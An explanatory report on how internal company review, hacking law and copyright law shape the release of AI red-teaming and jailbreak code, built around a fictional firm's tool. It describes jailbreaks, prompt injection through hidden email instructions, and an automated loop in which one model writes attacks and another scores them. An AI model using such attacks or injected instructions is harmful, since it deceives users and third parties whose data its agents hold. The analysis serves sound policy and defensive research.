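# How company review shapes the release of code for attacking AI systems

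## What AI attack code is and what a company can choose to release

AI attack code is software that generates, runs or scores attacks on AI systems. It usually targets large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the agents that companies build on these models, which can browse the web, read email or run commands for a user. Security teams inside AI companies write such code to test their own products. Some want to publish it so that others can run the same tests, but they generally need their employer's permission. The company decides whether the code may be published in a release review, which covers ownership, law, security and policy. A company that publishes the code cannot choose who downloads it and benefits from it.

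### Attacks on AI systems, and the people on each side

Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. A red team can send exactly the same prompts as a real attacker, but the two differ in who sends the prompts and what happens to the results.

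A jailbreak is input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, for example, the user asks the model to play a character who would answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven known attacks on eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and 18.65% of the same requests in jailbreak form. The rate of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points in the smaller models but fell in three of the larger ones.

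Prompt injection works through a third party. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions divert the system from its user's task. People often confuse this with jailbreaking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by their aims and by where the attacker stands: a jailbreaker is typically the user, typing straight into the model, whereas the hidden instruction sits in outside data that the agent fetches for itself. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, when users type instructions meant to override those of the application.)

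The underlying weakness, according to NIST, is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous. It warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may be much worse and harder to counter, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit what a system can do after a successful attack.

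Attack code, like much ordinary security software, is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, give remote-desktop programs as an example of such software. Support staff use them to repair computers from afar, and intruders use them to keep access to a network. The two uses overlap even more with attack code, because defenders protect a system by running the attack on it.

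The defenders are a mixed group. A model's developer can retrain it and may well have its own red team. NIST notes that firms building products on somebody else's model can inherit its weaknesses, and they may add new ones when they connect it to their own data and tools. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the bank Capital One, recommends red teaming to any organisation that wants to deploy a language model safely. Academics check developers' claims and invent defences. Small companies often have no security staff to spare, so they depend more than the other defenders on tools that someone else has written.

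Attackers include hobbyists, who break chatbots for fun or to show that they can; criminals after money or data; and state agencies with budgets and engineers. Lent and colleagues point out that attackers with criminal or national-security motives have strong reasons to turn a newly published weakness into a working attack quickly, while defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and the systems they already run.

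### One project, five things to publish

Larkfield, a fictional company, develops a language model and sells access to it. Four people on its security team have written a tool that tests chatbots automatically. The tool runs the loop that Purpura and colleagues find in most automated red teaming. One model writes an attack, the software sends it to the target chatbot, and a second model scores the reply. The first model then receives the score, revises the attack and tries again.

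After a year, the project folder holds the loop, a document about a jailbreak method the team discovered, and the code that carries out that method. It also holds 2,000 prompts that got past Larkfield's chatbot and those of several competitors, and a small model the team trained on those prompts to write new ones. The team asks to publish "the tool", and the reviewers have to find out which of these things the team means.

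Maple and colleagues offer a useful test, which is to ask whether each item merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

A security engineer at another company can learn from a written description of the method that this kind of failure exists and start looking for the cause, but she cannot tell whether her own chatbot has the problem until somebody rebuilds the attack. An attacker who has only the description must also rebuild it. This rebuild time largely determines what withholding code can achieve, and it may differ between attackers and defenders. Lent and colleagues fear that attackers may take advantage of the period when well-meaning engineers are still re-implementing a paper.

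The loop without the attacks is a testing framework. Public tools built around such a framework include garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Microsoft reports that it used PyRIT to test a Copilot product on several thousand malicious prompts in hours instead of weeks. Defenders and attackers both gain from this speed, and defenders can also repeat a test exactly after a fix. An attacker with only the framework still has to supply the attacks, but some published frameworks include them. PyRIT's first release contained well-known jailbreaks that were already public. SpecterOps, the security firm that published *Jailbreaker* (2026), built a registry of attack techniques into its own framework so that testers can select, run and compare them in one place. Before approving "only the framework", a reviewer should check what attacks come with it.

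Code for one attack carries out a single method. The engineer at the other company can use it to try that method on her chatbot the same afternoon, but she learns nothing about other methods. The attacker doesn't have to spend time rebuilding the method and can make new prompts when the old ones stop working. A common compromise is to release the code but restrict access to the prompts. *PAPILLON* (2024), which presents a jailbreak tool that mutates prompts and judges the results, promised the full implementation to the public but reserved the jailbreak prompts for verified researchers. Anyone who can run the code can make their own prompts, so the restriction is effective only against people who can't run it.

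Payloads are the specific prompts or data that make an attack work, as distinct from the software that delivers them. Larkfield's file of 2,000 prompts takes almost no engineering to use. A defender can replay it against their own system, and a hobbyist can paste from it into a chat window. Payloads also become less effective over time, because a developer that has the file can train its model to refuse exactly those prompts. Maple and colleagues warn that this inflates test scores without making the model more robust. Payloads can keep working against open-weight models, since no developer can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

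A list of plainly harmful requests is less dangerous than a list of working jailbreaks, and researchers have shared lists of harmful requests freely. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) surveyed thirteen collections of requests for malicious code and found that all thirteen were released openly, with no form to fill out for access.

The last of Larkfield's five items is the trained attacker model, an AI model trained to find attacks on other models. It writes new payloads for each target. A developer can repeatedly train its own model against such an attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Someone hostile could use the same model to search for a way around each fix. Of the five items, this one probably offers the most to a well-equipped user, whether hostile or defensive, and rather less to a hobbyist or small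 company without the hardware to run it. Opinions differ on releasing automated attackers. The academic paper *AgenticRed* (2026) promises to publish the best attack systems that its method has designed.

### What the reviewers can decide

Larkfield's reviewers can approve a full release. *SoK* (2025), which compares attacks and defences for language models, released all its jailbreak prompts, attack implementations and model outputs, but warned that they "could also lower the barrier to bypassing safeguards".

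The reviewers can delay the release. The file of prompts works against competitors' chatbots as well as Larkfield's own, so the reviewers might want those companies to hear of it first. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Other delays have no such purpose, or none that anyone states, and a delay without a date can become a refusal that nobody announces. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) answers "No" to the question whether its code is open and adds only that the code "will be released later".

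They can release only part of the work. Larkfield might publish the description and the framework but keep the prompts and the attacker model. It might also choose a gated release, giving the riskier items only to vetted people or organisations. *CIPHER* (2026) plans to make its core framework public and to release high-risk attack modules either in sanitised form or only to verified academic researchers who ask. Maple and colleagues held back more. They published their methods, classification of attacks and results, withheld the code and prompts, and reserved the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Researchers do not agree on which part is dangerous. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) made the opposite choice from *PAPILLON*, releasing the test prompts and some practice targets but not the engine that runs them.

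They can also refuse to release the tool. Larkfield's team then keeps using it internally, and the company's customers benefit from whatever the team fixes. A small company that runs a different supplier's model gets neither the tool nor the fixes. Attackers can't get the tool from Larkfield, but they may be able to find or build a similar one elsewhere.

### What outsiders can know about a review

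Reviews are confidential, which limits what anyone can say about their effects. Suppose that a year later Larkfield has published a paper on its jailbreak method but no code. The reviewers may have refused, or the team leader may have expected a refusal and never applied. Perhaps nobody found time to tidy the code, or the sales department wanted to keep an advantage over competitors. A reader of the paper can't tell which of these happened.

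NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives authors a checklist, which *AutoRed* (2025) reproduces. Authors may answer "No" to the question about open code, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. An author at Larkfield could therefore publish without mentioning an internal review.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. These agents use AI to attack computers, whereas the tools covered here attack AI itself. Of the 54 papers, 21 released their code and six more printed offensive prompts without the full code. Four reported withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention availability. Lent and colleagues checked 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language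 technology and found that 36% had no usable code, including those with broken links or empty repositories. Neither survey could determine whether an empty repository resulted from, for example, a lawyer's veto or a forgotten upload.

Employees occasionally tell the press about their company's review process. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting of research to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company also blocked some publications that revealed vulnerabilities in other AI systems, so as not to appear hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research. These accounts concern publication review of papers, which is separate from the approval process for code.

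Evidence about review therefore comes in three grades. The best is documented review, in which a company statement, an internal record or an identifiable participant shows that reviewers considered the material and that their decision stopped, delayed or changed its release. Maple and colleagues describe something close to this. They report that a member organisation asked for margins of error on the most sensitive results, and that they withheld each system's scores by type of harm because the benchmark could not yet provide those margins. But MLCommons is a consortium rather than a single company, and the condition applied to test results rather than attack code. The DeepMind accounts are the same kind of evidence but weaker, because they rely on anonymous sources.

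The announced choice ranks below that. A company says it is withholding something and gives a reason, usually misuse. The announcement is good evidence of what the company did and the reason it was willing to give in public. It does not establish who made the decision, or whether the reviewers would have allowed a release if the team had asked.

The lowest grade is non-release without explanation. For example, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* leaves out its engine, and *Memory Injection Attacks* postpones its code release without giving a date. Counting such cases gives some indication of how much code defenders have to do without, but none of them is evidence that a review stopped a release.

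## How internal release review works

An engineer who wants to publish attack code usually starts by filling in a form. Most companies keep their review rules private, so the best public account comes from Google, which publishes a copy of its staff documentation on open source. The public copy omits some material that Google could not share, and Google tells its employees to use the internal one.

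The public copy is best read as a description of how Google worked in about 2020 and 2021. It has special rules for the 2020 internship season, mentions a policy on wording that will take effect "later in 2020", and supplies a copyright notice dated 2021. The outline is probably still right, but Google may have changed details internally since then.

### From a project folder to a public repository

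Google's *Releasing Code* divides the process into four steps: prepare, stage, get approval and release. These steps apply to official products, interns' projects and side projects alike. Sharing code with a partner company also counts as a release, unless Google's lawyers have already made an agreement that covers it. If Larkfield had the same rule, its team would need either the reviewers' approval or a separate contract even to share the attack tool only with vetted researchers.

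To prepare a project, the engineer names it, writes a short guide for users, adds a licence and moves any code that Google doesn't own into a separate folder. She also removes confidential details, such as code names, internal file paths and colleagues' email addresses. Google's *Preparing For Release* warns that deleting these from the latest version isn't enough. Version control, which records every change to the code, keeps the deleted text in its history, where any reader can find it.

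She then stages the code by putting it where the reviewers can read it, normally in an internal repository. A program called Cross scans it for missing licences and files that seem to belong to somebody else. Under the security policy described in Google's *Hosting Options*, she may not put the code on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, until the open-source office approves it. This applies even to a private GitHub repository, although Google was testing an exception for low-risk projects.

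To get approval, a Google employee files an entry in an internal tracking system and requests a review from each listed approver. Approvers can comment, ask for changes or approve. According to Google's *Releasing and Publicizing*, once they have all approved, the employee receives an email with the next steps and copies the code to a public repository. Unless the project is an official product, the employee must add a notice that Google does not officially support it.

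Snippets of fewer than 100 lines and updates to projects that Google has already released get a much lighter check. The line limit makes sense for protecting valuable software, but a short script can carry out a complete attack, and a working jailbreak may be a single paragraph of text. For updates, Google's *Accepting Contributions* lets the team continue without the open-source office's review, though the team should contact the office before making "significant changes to the project's scope". A team could therefore get approval for an empty testing framework and add the attacks in the next version. If the framework's stated purpose was always to run attacks, an engineer could honestly say that its scope had not changed.

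Any code that accompanies a paper must also go through the four steps, so Larkfield's researchers could get permission to publish a paper one month and be refused permission to release its code the next.

### What the reviewers check, and who decides

Google's *Getting Approval* lists the main things reviewers look for. Two protect the business. The code should not contain anything linked to Google's "secret sauce", such as its ranking and filtering methods, and sharing it should help users and "not just our competitors". Most of the others are legal. Reviewers check that the engineer has separated out third-party code and complied with its licences, that the project raises no patent or privacy issues, and that it doesn't violate any country's laws. For attack code, the relevant laws include those on hacking and exports.

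Google also requires legal review of any code that sends data about users back to the company, or that "affects or transmits third-party content". A tool that sends prompts to another company's chatbot and stores the replies could well fall under the second description.

The employee's manager makes the central decision, which is whether the project is okay to release. Google gives managers this job because the open-source office often doesn't know enough about the project. A manager who is unsure can pass the decision up to a director or vice-president. Google encourages managers to say yes "unless there's a good reason not to". Its examples of work that might not be okay to release are a proprietary algorithm, a project that competes undesirably with Google's other interests, and a project that doesn't yet meet its team's own standards for testing or documentation.

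Misuse by outsiders isn't among the examples, though a manager can refuse release on that ground. The decision then depends heavily on who the manager is. The head of a red team will probably understand the danger of an attack tool better than a licensing specialist, but may also want the team's work released.

Google's open-source office describes its primary focus as licensing and legal issues, and it warns engineers not to rely on it alone. They must make sure that the code has no security implications "for Google" that the security team hasn't reviewed. That wording clearly covers a forgotten password or a description of an internal server, but it is much less clear whether it covers a tool that breaks someone else's chatbot without affecting Google's systems.

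### The benefit-and-risk test for machine learning

Google does check for harm to other people when a release includes machine-learning code, trained models or datasets. It reviews every such release against its AI Principles, a short public statement of how it intends to develop AI. The attack loop, the 2,000 prompts and the attacker model in Larkfield's folder would each require this review.

Until February 2025, Google's *AI Principles* listed four factors for reviewers to consider when a technology had more than one use. The first was its primary purpose and likely use, including how closely it was "related to or adaptable to a harmful use". The others were whether it was unique or generally available, whether its use would have a significant impact, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. A separate list named applications that Google would not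 pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Those factors suit jailbreak tools rather well, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. Larkfield's testing framework resembles several that are already public, which counts in favour of release. Its attacker model is easy to misuse and has few public equivalents, which both count against release. The factors had no weights, so two careful reviewers could still have disagreed about the code for a single attack.

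Google rewrote its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. The headlines were about Google dropping its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but the rewrite also removed the four factors. The current edition commits the company to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same wording on 24 September 2026 in *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*.

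The earlier edition stated the balancing test in a nearly identical sentence, but the rewrite removed the guidance on how to strike the balance. Some of that guidance remains in *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, where Google promised to consider whether its work requires "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology.

The change probably gives reviewers more discretion over attack code. An engineer can argue for release by citing the new commitment to advance safety and security research and share what Google learns, while a reviewer can object by citing the foreseeable risks. But neither can still cite a written rule about considering how easily someone could adapt the technology to do harm. The removal of the list of banned applications matters less here, because a tool for testing chatbots was never obviously a weapon.

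According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), experts still use the Principles to guide their reviews of the company's AI launches, and a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. An attacker model might therefore go to more senior reviewers than the software that runs it.

### What other companies publish

Microsoft requires its staff to register every release of source code or other content with their business and legal team. Content includes text and data, so a file of jailbreak prompts would need registering even if it were released without software. The engineer answers questions online, and some answers trigger a business and legal review. Microsoft says this depends on the use, the licence "or other conditions", but does not list those conditions publicly. The review may cover the business case, the plan for making the project a success, and the handling of intellectual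 property.

Microsoft appears to be stricter than Google about later additions. A team must file a new request if it adds a feature outside the scope of the original release or unreleased Microsoft code that it didn't write. An engineer who got approval for an empty framework could still argue about what the original scope was.

Microsoft, like Google, seems to leave the decision to people close to the team. Jeff McAffer, who then ran Microsoft's open-source office, said in about 2017 that the company had no central approval body. In *The open source program at Microsoft*, an interview published by TODO Group, an association of company open-source offices, he said that his office left most decisions to local management but set central policies on intellectual property and security.

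Reviewers at Microsoft have allowed the release of several attack tools. Microsoft released Counterfit, which automates attacks on older kinds of machine-learning system, in 2021, and PyRIT in 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced a framework built on PyRIT that lets developers run red-team tests as part of their ordinary work. They can use it, for example, to check whether a fix also stops variants of the original attack. These releases show that Microsoft has no general ban on releasing attack code, but not whether reviewers asked for anything to be removed first.

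Other large companies publish less:

- IBM makes employees take a training course every year before they work with open source, and more than 60,000 do so. Its approval software adjusts to the risk: some requests need no approval, while others need the consent of legal and business executives. IBM holds reviews for new projects but doesn't give the criteria.
- At Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a central team advises and the product teams "get to make the final call", as the open-source strategist Tom Callaway put it in RedMonk's *The New Builders*, an interview that AWS sponsored.
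- Meta, when it was still called Facebook, had internal tools that guided projects through a review and helped staff spot bottlenecks, according to a profile by the TODO Group. The profile has nothing on what the reviewers looked for.
- NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a guide to the company's open-source work updated in April 2026, counts more than 1,000 projects and 500 models but contains no release rules.

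The bank Citi has made its open-source policy public, and FINOS, a finance-industry group, offers an annotated copy, the *Reference FOSS Policy*, for other firms to adapt. Under the policy, the company supports publication when it is "a benefit to the Company" and does not present "unacceptable risk". That most naturally means risk to the bank, though a reviewer could read it to include risk to people outside the bank.

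None of these companies appears to have published a dual-use test for attack code, though the factors that Google dropped in 2025 came closest. The test that Maple and colleagues proposed, whether an item materially reduces the effort needed to exploit a weakness, could be added to any of these forms as a single question. Some companies may already ask it. Google removed parts of its documentation before publishing it, and Microsoft keeps its detailed guidance behind a staff login, so the absence of a public test is weak evidence about what reviewers do in private.

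### Who owns the code, and what it gives away

A company will want to know whether it owns the code before anyone asks whether the code is dangerous, and in most cases it does own it. Google's *Creating* states that the company "generally owns the IP rights" (intellectual property rights, including copyright and patents) to anything an employee develops while working there. According to Business Insider's *Google can claim rights over code that its employees write*, the employment agreement covers work that relates to Google's business or draws on its confidential information, and similar policies are common at other large technology companies. If Larkfield's contracts are similar, an engineer who rebuilt the jailbreak tool at home on her own laptop would probably still need permission to publish it.

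A Google employee who wants to keep the copyright in a project can ask the company to waive its claim. The request goes to the Invention Assignment Review Committee, which is separate from the open-source office and follows its own procedure.

Patents can delay a release. In Europe, an inventor who publishes an invention before applying for a patent usually can't get one, while American law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply. A company that might want to patent its method for finding jailbreaks therefore has good reason to file first, and the code has to wait while lawyers draft the application. Google's default licence, Apache, also lets users use any of the contributor's patents that the code would otherwise infringe, so releasing the code gives away part of a patent's value. Even so, Google's system merely notifies the patent reviewer unless the engineer has a specific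 concern.

Third-party code also raises licensing problems. Attack tools are often based on published research, and a researcher who puts code online without a licence hasn't given anyone permission to redistribute it. Google's *Common rules* bar employees from contributing to outside projects that have no licence. A team that has copied from such a project must get the author's permission or write its own version. Collections of prompts raise the same issue, since they also have authors.

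Trade secrets in tests are the hardest material to clean up. The law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner keeps it secret, and tests built for an unreleased product can reveal details about it. Suppose Larkfield is secretly building an assistant that can pay bills. Publishing a test that tries to trick the assistant into paying the wrong person would reveal the feature to competitors. Removing the product's code name wouldn't help, because the test itself describes the feature. The team can leave the test out or wait for the product to launch.

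### Larkfield's tool meets Google's list

Suppose Larkfield has adopted Google's list and the team submits its whole folder. The table gives one plausible set of findings.

| Check | What Larkfield's reviewers find | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sauce | Some tests reveal how the chatbot's safety filter works | Narrow: the team removes those tests |
| Help to users as well as competitors | Customers could test their own chatbots, but rivals get a free tool | Usually none; could stop the release if the manager cares most about rivals |
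| Third-party code | The scoring software includes code from a university project with no licence | Delay: the team asks the author or rewrites it |
| Patents | The jailbreak method may be patentable | Delay: the lawyers file first |
| Privacy | Some of the 2,000 prompts come from customers' conversations | Narrow: the team deletes them |
| National laws | The tool has attacked competitors' live services | Delay for legal advice; could stop the release |
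| AI Principles | The attacker model can write new attacks for many targets | Narrow or stop |
| Manager's decision | The manager must judge whether the whole project is okay to release | Approval by default; could stop the release |

Most of these findings would cause the same trouble for harmless software. A calendar app containing unlicensed code would have to wait just as long. If Larkfield eventually published the framework six months late and without the attacker model, the delay might be due to the university's licence and the patent application, with worry about attackers explaining only why the model was missing.

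The code for the team's one jailbreak method is the hardest item to decide on. The team wrote it, it contains no customer data, and it reveals nothing about Larkfield's products. Once the lawyers have filed their patent application, the only remaining grounds for withholding the code are the AI Principles and the manager's judgement. A reviewer who thinks attackers could easily rebuild it will see little foreseeable risk in releasing it, while one who thinks rebuilding would take months may refuse. Their disagreement is largely about how long rebuilding would take, a factual question that Google's published list gives them no way to settle.

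Google's list also has no question about whether the makers of other vulnerable chatbots know of the weakness. *Preparing For Release* recommends that projects set up a process for coordinated disclosure, but this is for flaws that people find in the released software. A jailbreak tool exploits flaws in other companies' products, and Larkfield's reviewers would have to think of warning those companies unprompted.

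### How long review takes

The companies report short review times for software in general. Google estimates that the first steps take an engineer between ten minutes and an hour, reviews typically take a couple of days, and the whole process usually takes less than a week. If any reviewer takes more than three working days, the engineer can ask the open-source office to step in. Yahoo's open-source office reviews submissions on Monday mornings, according to *Publishing your Project*, so a project that arrives late on Monday waits a week. Attack code may well take longer, particularly if it needs legal advice or a patent application, but none of the companies gives a separate figure for it.

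Business Insider reported a much longer wait. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist, had run an open-source project called Elemental for years before joining the company. Poulson asked Google to waive its claim to the project, which meant explaining why the code didn't compete with Google's business and getting approval from senior staff. After a year-long review, Google let Poulson keep the copyright but retained the right to patent the work. By then Poulson had stopped maintaining Elemental because of the uncertainty, which Poulson said "killed the project."

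Poulson's experience is poor evidence of how long a red team waits for permission to publish, because Elemental was not attack code and the delay came from the ownership committee rather than from release review. It does show how a review can end a project without refusing it. Another former Google engineer, Hector Martin, asked the same committee about two projects and got approval for one. Martin said the committee rejected the other and "didn't give a reason or explain anything".

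Amazon may once have been just as slow. *The new AWS* quotes someone who recalled that approval for open-source work there took more than 12 months, and that the work then had to be released from a private account. Amazon has since relaxed its rules for small contributions, which are a much smaller matter to approve than a new attack tool. David Nalley, who directs open-source strategy at AWS, told TFiR that most of its software engineers can now send fixes to outside projects "with almost no approval process".

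Some engineers never ask for permission to contribute code, so a company's records of refused requests would not include them. Jonathan Cross worked at Google for five years and wanted to write code for outside projects on computer security and privacy. After reading the contract and internal policies, Cross decided that asking permission for each small contribution would create an "absurd amount of overhead" and gave up on the idea. Cross has contributed to hundreds of projects since leaving Google.

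## The laws and contracts that make company lawyers cautious

Larkfield's team has used its tool to attack competitors' live services, so the reviewers have sent it to the company's lawyers. The lawyers must consider both what the team has already done with the tool and what could follow from publishing it. Most of the relevant laws deal mainly with using a tool. Only some of them apply to a person who writes or distributes one without attacking anything.

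### American hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, going beyond the access one has, and deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code. It has no general ban on publishing hacking tools. To convict a publisher, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the publisher conspired with an attacker or meant to help one. The act does ban trafficking in passwords and similar access details, but only when it is done with intent to defraud.

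Using the tool is riskier, though less so than many researchers feared before 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* reports that in May of that year the department told its prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Under the policy itself, the department's *9-48.000*, a charge of exceeding authorised access also requires that code or configuration, not just a contract, divide the computer into separate areas, such as files or user accounts. Prosecutors may not bring such a case merely because someone broke the terms of a web service that lets the public register without human intervention, as most chatbots do.

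If a Larkfield engineer opens an ordinary account with a competitor and persuades its chatbot to give a forbidden answer, she has probably broken the terms of service, but she hasn't clearly entered a part of the computer that was closed to her. Prompt injection can be more serious. If she hides instructions in an email that make a stranger's AI agent send her the stranger's private files, her conduct is much closer to the department's example of a chargeable case, in which a user gets into somebody else's account.

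Under the policy, research is in good faith if the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results primarily to make that class of machines or services safer. Publication matters mainly to the third condition. Larkfield could argue that a public tool makes chatbots in general safer, and a prosecutor could reply that it makes them easier to attack. Neither could cite a rule, because the policy doesn't mention publishing tools. It does say that using "a novel or sophisticated technique", as almost any newly discovered jailbreak does, can increase the need for deterrence.

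A researcher can also lose this protection. If a competitor sends Larkfield a clear letter withdrawing permission to use its service, the department will treat any later access as unauthorised. The policy is guidance for government lawyers and gives defendants no enforceable rights. It also doesn't bind companies, which can bring their own civil claims under the CFAA, as Microsoft did over a tool for bypassing image-model safeguards.

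### Britain and Germany, where supplying a tool can be a crime

British law is more worrying for a publisher. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (*Computer misuse offences*, on the government's legislation site) makes it an offence to make or supply an "article" intending it to be used in certain computer crimes, to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in them, or to obtain one for such a purpose. An article includes any program or electronic data, so both Larkfield's software and its file of 2,000 prompts could count. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

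The part about belief is difficult for a well-meaning company. Larkfield may hope that only defenders will use its tool and still expect a few of the several thousand people who download it to be criminals. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, suspicion alone isn't enough. The act doesn't define "likely". Under the guidance, prosecutors should look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, including whether the supplier sent it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly.

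Prosecutors should also ask whether someone developed the article solely to commit an offence, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether it has many existing users. An established testing framework should do well on these questions. A new tool has no users at release, however respectable its makers are. The release review could make matters worse. If a reviewer writes that criminals will probably use the attacker model and the company releases it anyway, a prosecutor could use the memo as evidence that the company believed this.

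The offence still depends on what people are likely to do with the tool. Section 3A applies to articles for use to gain unauthorised access, impair a computer or cause serious damage through one. That probably includes code for stealing data from other people's agents, but not a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write an insulting poem. Larkfield's lawyers should therefore worry much more about prompt injection than about role-play jailbreaks, even though the same framework could run both.

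Lewys Martin, one of the Crown Prosecution Service's sentencing examples, pleaded guilty to section 3A offences, among others, in a case about attacks that overwhelmed the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. His case is very different from a security team publishing its test code, but section 3A contains no exemption for research. A company has to rely on lacking the necessary intent or belief, or on prosecutors deciding that a case isn't in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who was informally assured by a senior police officer that prosecution wouldn't be in the public interest. Industry groups replied that a firm can't build a business or buy professional insurance on the basis of an informal assurance.

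The government's planned change to the act may not help publishers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers, and the King's Speech of May 2026 included plans to amend the act. People briefed on the proposals told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the tests personally and stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold in a sector of nearly 70,000.

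That description includes no protection for supplying a tool. It also leaves open whether a test run by an AI agent counts as one the researcher did personally, which matters for software that writes and sends its own attacks. Computer Weekly quotes Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 as saying that the drafters of the 1990 act never meant its access rules to accommodate "agentic red-teaming" at machine speed. The final defence could be broader, because the Home Office said it was still refining its proposal. In July 2026 the reform was still waiting for a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*.

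Germany's equivalent is section 202c of its Criminal Code, known as the hacker paragraph. It punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, selling, distributing or otherwise providing computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence" (translated from the text in the Partei des Fortschritts' *Positionspapier*, 2024). Publishing can therefore breach it, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the section narrowly, holding that it covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it in order to commit such offences, and that being suitable for crime is not enough. That reading should protect most dual-use testing frameworks.

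Germany's professional society for computing, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), has criticised the section since its introduction in 2007. In August 2026 it again objected that German law criminalises spying on data, and preparing to do so, regardless of motive. British companies, however, told The Record that Germany has less restrictive rules than Britain.

In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law meant to end legal uncertainty for security research (BMJ 2024). The draft would have protected researchers under section 202a, which covers the break-in itself, but left section 202c, which covers preparation, unchanged. According to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, the reasoning was that if the research is no longer an offence, preparing for it can't be one either. Marco Buschmann, then justice minister, also said that ethical hackers lack the intent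 that section 202c requires. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, thought the draft didn't go far enough, according to heise online's *CCC*.

Buschmann's argument works better for a researcher who tests a system and reports the flaw than for a company that releases the test to everybody. Parliament never passed the draft. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the present coalition has promised researchers legal certainty, but that the ministry could give no timeline. It also mentions credible accounts of researchers who did not publish or report weaknesses because they feared prosecution.

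### Copyright law and the exemption that AI researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A separate provision bans supplying a tool for this if its maker designed it primarily to break such locks or markets it for that, or if it has little other commercial use. Publishing can clearly breach this provision. Copyright owners can sue without proving that the publisher meant any harm, but a criminal case requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain.

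It isn't clear that a jailbreak breaks any such lock. A chatbot's training to refuse certain requests controls what it writes, and most of what it writes is not a locked-up copyrighted work. A lawyer could more easily argue that an attack breaks a lock if it extracts a secret system prompt or passages from copyrighted books.

Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to settle part of the question. Every three years, the office recommends exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, and supporters must show by "the preponderance of the evidence" that they need one (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024, final rule). One proposed exemption would have covered research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne were among the panelists at the April 2024 hearing (U.S.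 Copyright Office, 2024, hearing transcript).

The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, concluded that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. That is, companies were closing researchers' accounts, which a copyright exemption couldn't reopen. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these decisions, had supported an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

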